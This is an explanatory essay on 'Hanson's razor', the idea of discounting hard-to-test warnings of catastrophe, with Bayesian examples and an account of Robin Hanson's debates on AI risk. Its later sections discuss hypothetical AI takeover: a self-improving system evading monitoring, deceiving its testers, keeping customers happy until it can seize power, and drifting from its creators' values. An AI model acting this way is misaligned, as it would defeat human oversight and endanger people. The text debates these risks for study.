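# Hanson's razor and the discounting of catastrophe claims that are hard to test

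## What the razor says and where it comes from

Hanson's razor is the rule of thumb that the harder a warning of catastrophe is to test, the less one should believe it. The name seems to refer to the economist Robin Hanson, but it has no traceable first use, and Hanson does not appear to have stated the rule himself, so the wording given here is a reconstruction.

In philosophy, a razor is a principle for setting aside claims or explanations that do not deserve more attention. The best known is Occam's razor, which favours explanations that need fewer assumptions. Hanson's razor is easy to confuse with Hanlon's razor because the names differ by one letter, but the two are unrelated. Hanlon's razor is the advice never to blame malice for what stupidity explains well enough, and Robert J. Hanlon submitted it to a 1980 book of jokes about Murphy's law.

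Hanson teaches at George Mason University and writes the blog Overcoming Bias. His staff page there, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists degrees in physics, philosophy and social science, and work since 1988 on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probability estimates. He is a natural person to name this rule after because he has spent decades trying to make forecasters lose money when they are wrong, and the name may have no other basis.

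When somebody warns of an enormous harm, a listener applying the rule asks what anyone could feasibly observe now that would come out differently if the warning were false. If there is little or nothing, the listener lowers the probability they assign to the claim by some amount, called the testability discount.

Suppose a consultant announces that a hidden fault in the software of every large bank will erase all accounts on a single day twenty years from now, and that no inspection of the code can reveal it. The banks would work normally today whether or not the consultant is right. The claim is hard to test in the sense the razor requires, because no affordable observation available now would come out differently if it were false. A warning that a certain dam will fail in the spring floods is also alarming, but engineers can drill cores and measure seepage, and a sound dam gives different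 readings from a rotten one. The razor therefore doesn't apply to the dam warning. It would also stop applying to the bank claim if someone invented a cheap way to find the fault, since whether a claim is hard to test depends on the date and the budget as much as on its content.

### Bayes' rule and expected value

Lowering a probability for a reason requires some account of how probabilities ought to move. The usual one is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

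posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability one gives a claim before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a house has one chance in 10,000 of catching fire on any given night, so the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. The smoke alarm sounds on 95% of nights with a fire and on 0.5% of nights without one, because of burnt toast and cigarettes. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.95 divided by 0.005, or 190. Once the alarm sounds, the odds of a fire are 190 to 9,999, or about 1 to 53, which is a probability of a little under 2%.

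The alarm is almost certainly false, but a sensible person still gets up because checking has the higher expected value. Expected value is the average of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Checking the kitchen takes a minute, while sleeping through a real fire may kill several people, so checking is much better even if the chance of a fire is only 2%.

An alarm with no battery stays silent whether or not the house is on fire, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds of a fire unchanged. The same is true of the bank claim. Another day of normal banking is about as probable with the hidden fault as without it, so it gives no reason to believe or disbelieve the consultant. The main difficulty for the razor as a rule about probability is that a missing test doesn't change the odds. If a testability discount has a justification, it has to come from the prior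 or from the likelihood ratio of a different piece of evidence, namely the fact that somebody is making the claim at all.

Expected value also supports a rule that looks like the razor's opposite. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar should be for taking a risk seriously. Price complains that well-qualified commentators forget this when discussing existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

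The razor concerns how probable a danger is, while Price's principle concerns how improbable a danger must be before one may safely ignore it. A listener could cut the bank claim from one chance in 100 to one in 10,000, since nobody can test it, and still conclude that somebody should look into it because the world's savings are at stake. The two rules conflict when the discount grows as fast as the stakes do, as happens under a leverage penalty (a prior that shrinks in proportion to the number of people a claim says one person can affect). They can also conflict when someone takes the razor as advice about what to do.

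### Belief, argument and action

People who call a frightening claim untestable may want their audience to consider it less likely, to ask the claimant for more argument, or to wait before acting on it. A good reason to do one of these isn't always a reason to do the others.

"Believe it less" most plainly means assigning the claim a lower probability. A listener who does this commits to a number, or at least to a direction, and should explain where the discount comes from.

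A listener can ask a speaker for more argument without having a settled probability for the claim. Philosophers discuss such demands under the heading of the burden of proof. Pigliucci and Boudry, writing about disputes over pseudoscience, observe that skeptics and believers alike often shift the burden to the other side merely as a rhetorical move. They think the idea can still be useful within Bayesian decision theory, which combines probabilities with the consequences of acting on them. On that approach, how much argument a claimant must give should depend on how improbable the claim was to begin with and how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. This counts against the razor in the case of catastrophes, since wrongly dismissing a true warning may be the most harmful mistake possible. The claimant also cannot, by hypothesis, supply a test, so a listener who is open to persuasion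 has to ask for something argument can provide, such as a worked-out mechanism or a record of similar cases.

On the separate question of delay, Hanson said in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that it was then the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. He argued that people would know more about the problem later and that resources spent early have other uses, so early spending needs a compelling reason.

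That argument for waiting depends on whether delay will bring information and leave time to use it. It does not require the danger to be improbable. Someone who gives the bank fault one chance in three could reasonably wait ten years if by then the code will be easier to inspect and ten years will be enough to repair it. At one chance in a thousand, someone might still start now if the repair takes twenty years. A claim that is hard to test today may or may not become easier to test later.

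### How it differs from other razors

The most similar principle is the Sagan standard, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised in *Broca's Brain* (1979) and the television series *Cosmos*. It rules out claims whose evidence is too weak given how improbable they are. In the terms above, it takes a large likelihood ratio to overcome a low prior.

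David Hume made a similar argument about miracles in 1748, and the philosopher John Earman later tried to make it precise. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) summarises Earman's result, in which the probability of an uncommon event after n common ones is 1/(n+2). That is 1 in 100 after 98 ordinary days and 1 in 1,000 after 998. The probability never reaches zero, and Earman showed that testimony can often be strong enough to make the event credible. On this reckoning, an unprecedented disaster starts with a low probability that evidence can raise.

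Hanson's razor concerns the evidence people could get for a claim, whereas Sagan's standard concerns the evidence they already have. If a claim has no supporting evidence yet but is easy to test, it fails Sagan's standard for now, but Hanson's razor gives no reason to discount it.

The word "extraordinary" is also ambiguous, because an "extraordinary risk" can be an improbable one or merely an enormous one. *Extraordinary claims*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, reserves the word for claims that include unsupported details or break deep generalisations about how the world works. It explicitly excludes claims that are remarkable only for having important or extreme-sounding consequences. On that usage, the size of a predicted disaster does not by itself call for stronger evidence. One can accept this and still give large disasters a lower prior probability than small ones if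 the record shows that large ones are rarer, since that judgment rests on their frequency and not on how dreadful they would be.

Hitchens's razor comes from Christopher Hitchens, who wrote in 2007 that anything asserted without evidence can be dismissed without evidence. It leaves the burden of proof with whoever made the claim and lets others reject a bare assertion outright. It doesn't justify dismissing a long, careful argument for a danger that nobody can yet check, because such an argument is more than a bare assertion, though Hanson's razor would still lower the probability assigned to that danger.

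Two other rules do concern whether a claim can be tested. Under Karl Popper's criterion of falsifiability, a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could contradict it. The criterion does not measure how probable a theory is, so a theory that fails it may still be true.

In *Newton's Flaming Laser Sword*, the mathematician Mike Alder proposed a rule about what deserves debate. Under the weak form, people should not dispute a proposition unless precise logic or mathematics can show that it has observable consequences. Under the strong form, the claimant must list those consequences and prove formally that they follow. Alder acknowledges that the rule removes a good deal of nonsense but also seems to remove almost everything else, and that few people can get through life without opinions on politics or religion. He advises using it very cautiously.

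Neither Popper's criterion nor the weak form of Alder's rule would rule out the bank claim, because it predicts an easily observable event on a stated day, twenty years from now. Most serious warnings of catastrophe are like this. They can be tested in principle by waiting, but waiting is dangerous. Hanson's razor applies to such claims by degrees, so a claim that is somewhat hard to test loses some credibility but stays open for discussion.

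Hanson's razor is also the only one of these rules that is specifically about danger. Econlib's blog post *What Me Worry* (2006) defends a cruder rule of that kind. Its writer doubts all predictions of disaster, from global warming and avian flu to the hyperinflation that libertarians liked to forecast, but admits to having no time to examine each on its merits. One possible reason for the doubt is that people who want attention get into a "race to the scariest story". The writer accepts this but thinks it hardly strong enough to justify blanket skepticism, which seems right. Such skepticism discounts warming, for which thermometer readings are direct evidence, as heavily as rumours of a coup. The condition about testing would make Hanson's razor more discriminating, if that condition can be justified.

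### What Hanson has written about extraordinary claims

Hanson's reasons for discounting frightening claims concern the people who make them. According to the abstract of his paper *When Do Extraordinary Claims Give Extraordinary Evidence?*, which LessWrong's *Extraordinary evidence* dates to March 2007, a surprising claim on a dull topic is usually surprising evidence, because people rarely make such claims without good grounds. On interesting topics, people may gain by exaggerating or playing down what they know, and they also make mistakes. In Hanson's model, an extraordinary claim from a reliable, "low noise" person counts as extraordinary evidence, while the same claim from a "high noise" person is more likely to be an unusual error than an unusual truth. When a report passes along a chain of people, the noise grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

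Hanson's blog post *A Model of Extraordinary Claims* applies similar thinking to disasters. It grew out of a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about when Sagan's saying is appropriate. Yudkowsky thought it fitted claims with a very low prior, while Hanson thought it fitted topics on which people too easily claim more than their evidence can justify. In Bayesian terms, Hanson's concern was the likelihood ratio of someone making the claim, which shrinks when people would make it even if it were false.

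In the model, the chance of a disaster more severe than x falls as a power of x, namely x^−v, so that a larger v makes large disasters rarer. Hanson measures disasters by their magnitude, the logarithm of x. A claimant receives a noisy signal of how large the next disaster will be and then makes a public claim, with two rewards in view. Attention pays more for a bigger claimed disaster. Truth pays according to the probability the claimant had given to the disaster that in fact occurs. The claimant is also imperfectly rational and sometimes misses the best-paying claim. A listener who knows all this should correct the claim as follows:

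best estimate of magnitude = claimed magnitude − b − c·v

Here b is the exaggeration caused by the reward for attention, and is proportional to that reward. The term c·v corrects for noise, where c measures how erratic the claimant is. This correction matters more when large disasters are rare, because an error is then more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate.

Hanson notes that the correction does not depend on how improbable the claimed disaster was beforehand. Since magnitudes are logarithms, subtracting a fixed amount divides the severity by a fixed factor. If b and c·v add up to 2.3 in natural logarithms, the listener divides the claimed severity by about ten, whether the claimant spoke of a thousand deaths or a billion. Hanson believed that attention matters more in practice than noise, but conceded that the post had not shown it. He also granted in the comments that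 other models might give different results.

Hanson's post does not include a factor for how hard a claim is to test. The closest is the reward for truth, which claimants collect only after the disaster has happened and everyone can see how large it was. If nobody will check a claim until the claimant has retired or died, that reward has much less influence, so the claimant should exaggerate more to get attention. Listeners would then have grounds to discount claims more when they are hard to test. Hanson does not draw this conclusion in the post, but it follows if we also assume that claimants care less about being right when the check is far in the future.

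## How Hanson reasons about dangers that cannot yet be tested

Hanson's model of extraordinary claims is about other people's warnings. The danger he has argued about most himself is AI, which he and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 on the blog they then shared. The claim that a future machine will escape its owners' control and kill everyone is hard to test because nobody has built the machine. Hanson has long held that such a catastrophe is very unlikely and that it is too early to do much about it.

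### Why wait, and when not to

In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson agreed that AI would eventually deserve a good deal of effort, since it would be a large part of the world, but he disagreed about the timing. He asked the interviewers to imagine setting people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. Those people could have founded a field but would have had nothing to study. Hanson thought a field should start shortly before people need it, so that the time it takes to build roughly matches the time left, and he put human-level AI at least a century away.

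Hanson's view of how urgent the work is depends heavily on that century-long timeline. When the interviewers raised the possibility that such AI might arrive within twenty years and resemble existing systems, he said he had no objection to safety work based on that assumption, but he doubted the assumption. Anyone who expects such AI within a few years can accept his whole argument about fields and still conclude that the work is urgent.

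Hanson also thought that useful foresight resembles the way engineers design a nuclear plant. They consider how each part could fail, then each pair of parts, and change the design where the result would be disastrous. Most of the failures they imagine never happen, so Hanson did not object to preparing for accidents that nobody has seen. But the engineers have a particular plant to examine, and he doubted that anyone could do the same analysis for a system described only abstractly.

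Hanson named one situation in which waiting would be a mistake. Yudkowsky had argued that a single AI system could improve so fast that it would overpower the rest of the world before anyone could respond, a scenario now called "foom". Hanson accepted that if this could happen at any time, people would have to start acting now, because they could only act beforehand and wouldn't know how long they had. He thought foom was possible but less likely than Yudkowsky and others believed.

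The disagreement is largely about how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big jumps. Hanson illustrated this with two cases in which the average wait for human-level AI is two centuries. If it arrives in a single jump that could come in any year, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, or nearly 10% over twenty years. He granted that even the half a percent chance for next year is high enough to act on. If progress instead consists of many small steps, the wait might be 10% longer or shorter than two centuries, and the chance of human-level AI within twenty years is close to zero.

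Hanson's evidence for small steps came mostly from other kinds of innovation. Citations to research papers follow much the same distribution in every field, and the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of them. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. He saw AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a jump, but no bigger than others in seventy years of computing.

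Citations are a weak proxy for what a machine can do, and Hanson asked for better data. Researchers could build systems with different architectures, vary the effort they put into each, and measure how much the architecture matters. His view stands if it makes a difference of 10%, but if it makes a difference of a factor of 100, one team could suddenly leave all the others behind. People can therefore already gather evidence on the premise that would make waiting dangerous, even though the catastrophe itself is hard to test.

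### The 2023 position statement

After ChatGPT set off a new round of alarm, Hanson (2023) restated his position in *AI risk, again*, starting from economic growth. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. If past trends continue, sometime in the next few centuries it will go through a transition of roughly a decade and then double every few months or faster. Hanson thinks AI is the most likely cause of this transition. The change would be drastic, since an economy that doubles every three months is sixteen times larger after a year.

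Hanson also doesn't expect people to keep perfect control. Leaders of organisations already collect rents, meaning gains that their position lets them take at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers, and political and military leaders sometimes stage coups. With AI in charge of many ventures, he thinks these losses might double or quadruple. He finds that tolerable in a rich and growing world, provided each venture is only a small part of it.

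Extinction would take much more than that. One small venture would have to find an extremely powerful innovation and keep it from everyone else while its AI grew stronger than the rest of the world combined. Hanson grants that nothing we know excludes this, but he objects to giving it a high probability when it is so far from past experience. He says the three biggest innovations in history led to humans, farming and industry, and each time large parts of the world grew together, with no tiny part suddenly exterminating the rest. The human case is open to dispute, since our ancestors were once a small population and every other human species has died out.

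Hanson thinks a ten-year transition gives companies plenty of time to notice, through their usual testing of big computer systems, that an AI's behaviour has departed from its owners' goals. But he bases his estimate of a decade on very few earlier transitions, which provide little evidence of how short the next one could be. He also thinks another transition, to an even faster mode of growth, might plausibly follow within a year or two, which would give testers much less time.

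He added that the chatbots of early 2023 were especially unlike the self-improving agents with hidden intentions that people feared. That was fair then, but it is less true of the agents companies have since built from the same kind of model.

### Whether ordinary testing would notice

In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, questions the use of trends at all. He asks whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York by accident would cause human extinction. People would answer by working out the effects of the energy released and of losing the surrounding region, he argues, and nobody would object that the bomb breaks a historical trend by changing the world economy in minutes instead of years. He asks what rule people should use to tell when a trend applies, and suspects that they have to work out the mechanism first and only then choose trends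 that seem relevant.

Hanson answered in the comments that Shapira offered no other basis for estimating rates of change and appealed only to uncertainty. He has a point. The bomb example works because physicists have a tested account of what bombs do, and nobody has an equally good account of how fast an AI could improve itself. Without one, past rates are a reasonable place to start, but they can't show that a new mechanism is impossible, and Hanson doesn't claim that they do.

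Hanson's faith in testing held up less well. One commenter pointed out that Heartbleed, a flaw in an encryption library that much of the internet relied on, went unnoticed for about two years, and that Log4Shell, a flaw in other widely used software, lasted about seven. Another noted that some methods engineers use to test aircraft and medical software are hard to apply to machine-learning models. Hanson replied that businesses track revenue closely and would soon investigate if customers began leaving. But revenue reveals faults that annoy customers, and the second commenter observed that an AI that meant to seize power would have every reason to keep customers happy until it was ready.

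Hanson had a better argument about timing. A system far more intelligent than its owners could presumably deceive them, but Shapira could not use that later intelligence to explain why the owners had missed its early growth. A defender of foom therefore has to explain how a fairly weak system escapes notice. One explanation in the comments was that the system needn't deceive anyone, because developers often don't know what a model can do during training or for some time afterwards. Recording how often developers discover an important ability late would help test this explanation.

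### Seven assumptions at even odds

Hanson and Shapira debated for two hours in July 2024. Shapira put his own P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, at around 50%, and Hanson's at less than 1%. Hanson gets his low figure by counting what would have to happen:

1. A weak system improves itself by many orders of magnitude.
2. People fail to monitor and stop it.
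3. Its abilities improve across a broad range of tasks.
4. It has goals and plans, and acts on them.
5. It is not subservient to its creators.
6. Its values have changed from those of its creators.
7. No other AI notices and opposes its seizure of power.

In the debate Hanson called each of these "kind of unlikely". If each has an even chance and they are independent, the probability of all seven is

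0.5⁷ = 1/128 ≈ 0.8%

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If each assumption is given a probability of 60%, the product is 2.8%. At 70% it is 8.2%, and at 90% it is 48%, which is roughly Shapira's own estimate. Two people can therefore agree on the list of assumptions and the arithmetic and still reach estimates as far apart as these two did.

Shapira objected that the assumptions are not independent. When events are linked, the probability that they all happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If the first assumption has an even chance and each later one has an 80% chance once all the earlier ones hold, the result is 0.5 × 0.8⁶, or about 13%. Links between the assumptions can also lower the result, for instance if a company that saw its system improving at such a rate would watch it more closely than usual.

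Hanson accepted that there might be such links but asked Shapira what underlying event would make the assumptions come true together. Shapira answered that if a system has already improved by orders of magnitude and has goals that conflict with ours, monitoring has probably failed at some point. That is true, but it partly assumes what is in question, since a system that people had stopped early would never have got that far. A plainer fault in the list is that giving assumptions 5 and 6 even odds each comes close to counting one doubt twice, because a system whose values had moved far from its creators' would probably not be subservient to them either. Merging those two makes the product 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, which is already above Hanson's figure.

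Shapira also complained that anyone can make a view look improbable by writing it as a conjunction, a claim that several things are all true. He gave an example for the other side, in which expecting safety requires believing that AI laboratories have excellent security, that regulators can halt development at the dangerous moments, and so on. This shows that a long list proves little by itself. But the two lists rest on different assumptions about what happens by default. Humanity survives on Hanson's list if any one of the seven assumptions fails, whereas it dies on Shapira's unless every safeguard holds. Shapira's approach is right only if advanced AI is lethal without safeguards. Anyone who uses either list has to defend its default separately.

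Hanson's seven assumptions describe only one route to disaster. To get a P(doom) below 1%, he also needs every other route, including a slow loss of human control without foom, to be very improbable.

### Job automation as a warning sign

In the debate, Hanson said that people keep technologies in check by testing concrete versions of them. Once a technology exists in usable form, they can see what goes wrong, collect statistics and try it in different conditions. He thought AI was still too far from its dangerous form to test this way, so for now people should watch for signs that it was getting closer.

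Hanson chose job automation as the sign to watch. If machines began taking over job tasks much faster than the trend, and revenue flowed to the companies supplying the automation, he would want people to look closely at the areas where this was happening. He thought it was not at all crazy to expect that humans would still do some jobs better than AI in 2100. Shapira preferred to track how many kinds of task AI can do and how well, whether or not anyone has lost a job to it.

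Shapira compared humanity to a species of tiger watching early humans, to show why employment might be too late a signal. By the time the industrial revolution showed up in any statistics, the tigers had a few decades to respond, but natural selection needed hundreds of thousands of years to change them. They would have had to act when humans were still telling stories around campfires. Hanson replied that other species could barely monitor or coordinate anything, whereas people keep detailed records of economic growth and would see an acceleration build up over about five years.

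Hanson is right about the tigers, since laws and company policies can change far faster than genes. But the comparison does identify what matters, which is whether the warning comes early enough to respond. Five years might be enough to pass a law but not to solve a hard technical problem. Job statistics also lag behind what AI can do, because a firm first has to buy a system, learn to trust it and reorganise around it. An AI could become dangerous in the meantime.

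In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts about his own study of automation data from O*NET, a database that divides American work into about 800 kinds of job. People had rated how automated each job was on a scale from one to five. About 25 mostly mundane variables predicted half of the variation in these ratings, and this relationship had barely changed in twenty years. He also found that more automation had almost no effect on a job's wages or on the number of people doing it. If that still holds, employment figures might not show the change he wants to detect, and the automation ratings would be a better gauge.

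Most researchers have nevertheless been measuring employment, and they disagree about what it shows. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* cites a Stanford study that found a 13% fall in the early-career jobs most exposed to AI. By contrast, Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a 2025 finding by Eckhardt and Goldschlag that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations. Iscenko and Millet found in 2026 that job advertisements had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, which is early for chatbots to have caused it.

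SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, judged in 2026 that AI's effects on jobs so far were more nuanced than talk of a "jobs apocalypse" implies. Personnel managers reported seeing AI's influence mainly in merged roles and in hiring that never took place, while some layoffs blamed on AI seemed to have other causes, such as over-hiring during the pandemic. These findings don't settle whether Hanson's sign has appeared, because he asked how fast machines take over tasks and how much money their suppliers earn. But they suggest that economists might argue for some years over whether a real acceleration had begun, which would leave less time to respond.

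### Improbable, or too early

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) asked why early work on control is especially valuable if AI progress isn't unusually lumpy. He addressed the question to people who rejected Yudkowsky's scenario but still treated AI risk as a priority. In the scenario he considers most like the past, competing suppliers sell AI that improves gradually, and people deal with most problems as they appear. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars where passengers were waiting, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. An AI that took over a company would resemble managers who stop answering to the company's owners, a danger owners already know how to limit.

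These examples, like those of the nuclear plant and the people of the year 1000, support waiting, but they give no reason to think catastrophe is improbable. Nobody in the year 1000 could have done anything useful about nuclear war, yet nuclear weapons were eventually built. Only the seven assumptions and the historical record of innovation bear on how probable catastrophe is.

Gradual progress supports both conclusions, because it makes foom unlikely and means that problems will appear while there is still time to fix them. Hanson's advice to wait therefore depends on his low estimate of the probability of foom. He accepted in 2019 that waiting could be fatal if that estimate is wrong, so he would keep some people on the subject. Even when it is too early to work on a problem, he said, somebody should keep checking whether it is still too early, and he suggested that a dozen people, or perhaps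 a hundred, might be enough. He would divide effort among future scenarios roughly in proportion to their probability, with some extra for those with extreme consequences.

In *AI risk, again*, Hanson gives another kind of argument to people who say that even a tiny risk of extinction justifies large cuts in AI progress. He says such cuts might stop progress altogether, as he believes regulation largely did with nuclear power. This argument is about the harm the cuts could do, and it would be no stronger or weaker if the risk were 20%. Shapira was surprised by the reply, because the people he sides with mostly put the risk at 5% or more and don't need to argue from tiny probabilities.

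Hanson does not lower a probability in any of these arguments merely because a claim is hard to test. He comes closest with the assumption that people fail to monitor and stop the system. A disaster that evades all monitoring cannot be more probable than a disaster in general, because it is a more specific event. This gives listeners a reason to discount warnings of a danger that will hide from inspection, but the reason does not apply to a warning that is hard to test only because the machine does not exist yet.

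Hanson has even worried about listeners who discount too readily. He told AI Impacts that enthusiasts had been announcing the age of space colonies for fifty years, and that when the right time comes, people may wait too long because they have stopped believing it. He feared the same for AI, since some people had been saying for seventy years or more that robots were about to arrive. His remedy was for people to claim less when they give warnings. If a pipe holds, an engineer who said it would break soon loses credibility, but one who said only that it could break and should be fixed keeps some.

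## When difficulty of testing lowers a probability

Suppose a chemist warns that a new coating for ships' hulls will, over several decades, kill the plankton that most ocean fish depend on. A listener gives the warning a prior of 10%. A laboratory can test it by keeping plankton in tanks with the coating for a month. The plankton will sicken in 80% of trials if the danger is real, and in 5% if it isn't, since tanks sometimes go wrong for other reasons.

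The laboratory runs the trial and the plankton stay healthy. Out of 1,000 warnings like this one, 100 would be true and 900 false. The plankton would stay healthy in tests of 20 of the true warnings and 855 of the false ones, so the probability of the danger is now 20 in 875, or 2.3%. If the plankton had sickened, as they would for the other 80 true warnings and 45 false ones, the probability would have been 80 in 125, or 64%.

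Suppose nobody can run the trial because the coating exists only as a design. The listener has learned nothing and should stay at 10%. This is over four times the probability for the listener who saw healthy tanks, which is reasonable because only that listener has seen reassuring evidence.

Many claims are only partly hard to test. If the laboratory can run a test for only a week, plankton might sicken in 10% of trials when the danger is real and 5% when it isn't. Finding the plankton healthy would then lower the probability of danger only from 10% to 9.5%. The weaker the best feasible test, the closer the listener's probability stays to the prior.

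A claim that becomes hard to test only after it has failed a test is a different case. After the month-long trial, the chemist might say that the poison builds up too slowly to show in a tank within a month. That could be true, but of the 100 true warnings in every 1,000, the tanks would miss only 20, compared with 855 false warnings for which they would also find no poison. The new explanation therefore leaves the probability at 2.3%, where the failed test put it.

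### Difficulty of testing as evidence

Difficulty of testing, like any other fact about a claim, can be evidence for or against it. Suppose that 60% of false warnings are hard to test but only 20% of true ones are. Then 20 true warnings and 540 false ones among the 1,000 are hard to test, and a listener who learns that the coating warning is one of them should lower its probability to 20 in 560, or 3.6%. This testability discount is justified because true warnings are only a third as likely as false ones to be hard to test, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.6, or one third.

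In the same figures, the warnings that are easy to test include 80 true ones and 360 false ones, so the listener should raise their probability to 18% before anybody has tested them. Lowering the probability for one group always requires raising it for the other.

Oddly, these figures also make a warning that nobody can test less credible than one that has failed a test. An easily tested warning that fails the tank trial falls from 18% to 4.5%, which is still above the coating warning's 3.6%. If that seems implausible, the shares of 60% and 20% may be too far apart. With 60% and 40%, the coating warning falls only to 6.9%. With equal shares it doesn't fall at all, and if true warnings were more often hard to test than false ones, it would rise.

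These shares would be difficult to measure, since a researcher would need to know which hard-to-test warnings were true. So the case for a discount depends on general reasons to think false warnings are hard to test more often than true ones.

### Why false warnings might be harder to test

People repeat frightening claims for reasons that have little to do with whether they are true. They may enjoy the drama or want to show which side they are on. This creates a selection effect, meaning that the claims we hear are not a random sample of the claims that could be made. That alone is a reason to doubt frightening claims in general, testable or not. Difficulty of testing matters because refutation stops a rumour. A false story about poison in today's tap water loses its audience once the water company publishes its readings, but one about the tap water of 2060 can keep circulating because there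 are no readings yet to refute it.

According to Arbital, a claim is not extraordinary just because there are bad reasons for believing it. Bad reasons weaken the evidence from many people repeating the claim, but they don't affect the chemistry of hull coatings. A listener who can follow the chemistry and judges the danger from it needs this discount much less.

Claimants may also deliberately make their claims impossible to refute. A chemist who is sure of a danger has more reason to want a trial than one who privately doubts it, so avoiding naming a dose or a date when a trial is possible suggests doubt. This inference works only for difficulty that the claimant chose, such as vague wording, a needlessly distant date or withheld data. Even an honest chemist warning about a slow poison would have to say that the harm is decades away.

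David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who thinks people greatly overestimate existential risk, described a disputed case in *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. He had asked effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good it can, for a detailed argument that a pandemic could end humanity. They told him the details were an information hazard, meaning knowledge that could help somebody cause the harm. He asked one senior figure why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no response.

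Refusing to describe such a pathogen to a philosopher is weak evidence either way, because a responsible person who knew how to make it would refuse, and so would someone who didn't know how. The question about the CIA was better, because an honest claimant could confide in a security agency at little risk. But a critic's unanswered question doesn't show that nobody had confided in one.

The complaint that some theories of catastrophe make no near-term predictions is harder to assess. An astronomer who says an asteroid will strike in ten years can also say where a telescope should find it tonight. On this view, someone who claims to understand artificial minds well enough to be 99% sure that they will kill everyone should be able to predict something surprising about existing AI systems.

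This is a strong objection to the 99%. Going from a prior of 10% to 99% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 891. Finding sick plankton in the tank trial has a ratio of 16, so it would take three independent results of that kind. A theorist with no successful predictions has to get the whole factor of 891 from argument, and listeners can fairly ask which steps supply it. But the objection only counts against raising the probability, and gives no reason to go below 10%.

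The usual reply is that some true hypotheses predict very little early evidence. Suppose somebody in 1600, before astronomers had telescopes, guessed that Jupiter has moons. Nobody had reported seeing any, but nobody would have seen them with the naked eye, whether or not they existed. The lack of sightings therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Pierson gave Thorstad similar examples from 1750, when claims that people would one day reach the moon and wipe out smallpox would have sounded absurd and had hardly any evidence behind them.

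The reply shows that the guess that Jupiter has moons shouldn't be discounted for being hard to test, but it doesn't show that the guess was likely to be true. Somebody in 1600 could just as reasonably have guessed that Venus has moons, which it doesn't, so anyone who was confident about Jupiter was right by luck.

A lack of testable predictions counts against a view only if the rival view makes some. People who expect advanced AI to be safe and people who expect it to be deadly mostly expect the same thing in the near term, which is more capable systems doing more of the work. Where they agree about what can be observed so far, neither group can use the other's lack of distinctive predictions as an argument. A theory that implies today's systems should already be deceiving their testers does make a distinctive prediction, and the testers can check it.

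### What testing leaves behind

After testing, most of the remaining false warnings can be hard to test even if most were not at first. Suppose that half of 1,000 warnings are easy to test, and that 4% of the warnings in each half are true. Testers then refute 90% of the false warnings in the testable half and, for simplicity, none of the true ones.

| | Easy to test | Hard to test |
|---|---|---|
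| True | 20 | 20 |
| False before testing | 480 | 480 |
| False after testing | 48 | 480 |
| Share true after testing | 29% | 4% |

Of the 568 warnings that remain, 500 (88%) are hard to test. The share is this high because people checked most of the testable warnings and then stopped arguing about them. Someone who saw only the remaining warnings might conclude that people who worry about catastrophe prefer claims nobody can check, but the figures don't depend on any such preference.

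The testing changed the share of true warnings only among the testable ones, leaving it at 4% among those that are hard to test. So whether a listener should apply a discount depends on where their prior came from.

One listener might look at all the warnings now in circulation and estimate that 40 in 568, or 7%, are true. On learning that a particular warning is hard to test, this listener should lower the estimate for it to 4%. Another listener might have already reached 4% by considering how warnings arise, and applying the discount to that estimate would make it too low. Likewise, the 10% estimate for the coating needs some discount if it was the share of surviving warnings about chemicals that proved true, but none if it came from studying how this coating breaks down in seawater.

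Real testers also wrongly dismiss some true warnings. If they dismissed a fifth of them, as would happen in the tank trial, the share of true warnings among the testable survivors would be 25% instead of 29%. That is still about six times the share among the untested, which is a good reason to pay particular attention to a warning that has survived a serious attempt to refute it.

### Garfinkel's argument about predictable worry

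In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel describes a similar pattern, in which people who study existential risk tend to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord ranks AI as a greater risk than nuclear war or climate change, and he calls the case for AI risk the most speculative for any major risk in the book.

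Garfinkel imagines that you hear of a possible threat to human survival and, after a little thought, think there is a 10% chance that it is a major risk. If you could then get much clearer about it, there would be about a 90% chance that you would end up less worried. This is possible for some threats, such as climate change, where researchers have models they have reason to trust, evidence about past changes in temperature, and precise concepts such as sea level. People assessing AI have had to rely on loose concepts such as "intelligence", rough analogies, and the single precedent of human evolution. Study therefore removes most of the worry about threats that can be clarified, but leaves the worry about AI roughly where it began.

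When he wrote, the systems available for study included programs that played video games. The agents that companies now sell are closer to what people fear, so this risk has probably become easier to analyse, though it is still much harder to analyse than sea level.

Garfinkel doesn't think the pattern shows that anyone is irrational. In the comments he describes two slot machines, each of which either always pays or never pays. You can't see the payouts, and you think each machine has a 90% chance of being a dud. The first has a model number, so you can call the manufacturer and ask about it, but the second has no markings. You will probably soon learn that the first is a dud while still giving the second a 10% chance of paying, so you should then prefer the second. Similarly, he thinks we should tend to fear speculative risks more than risks that are easier to check.

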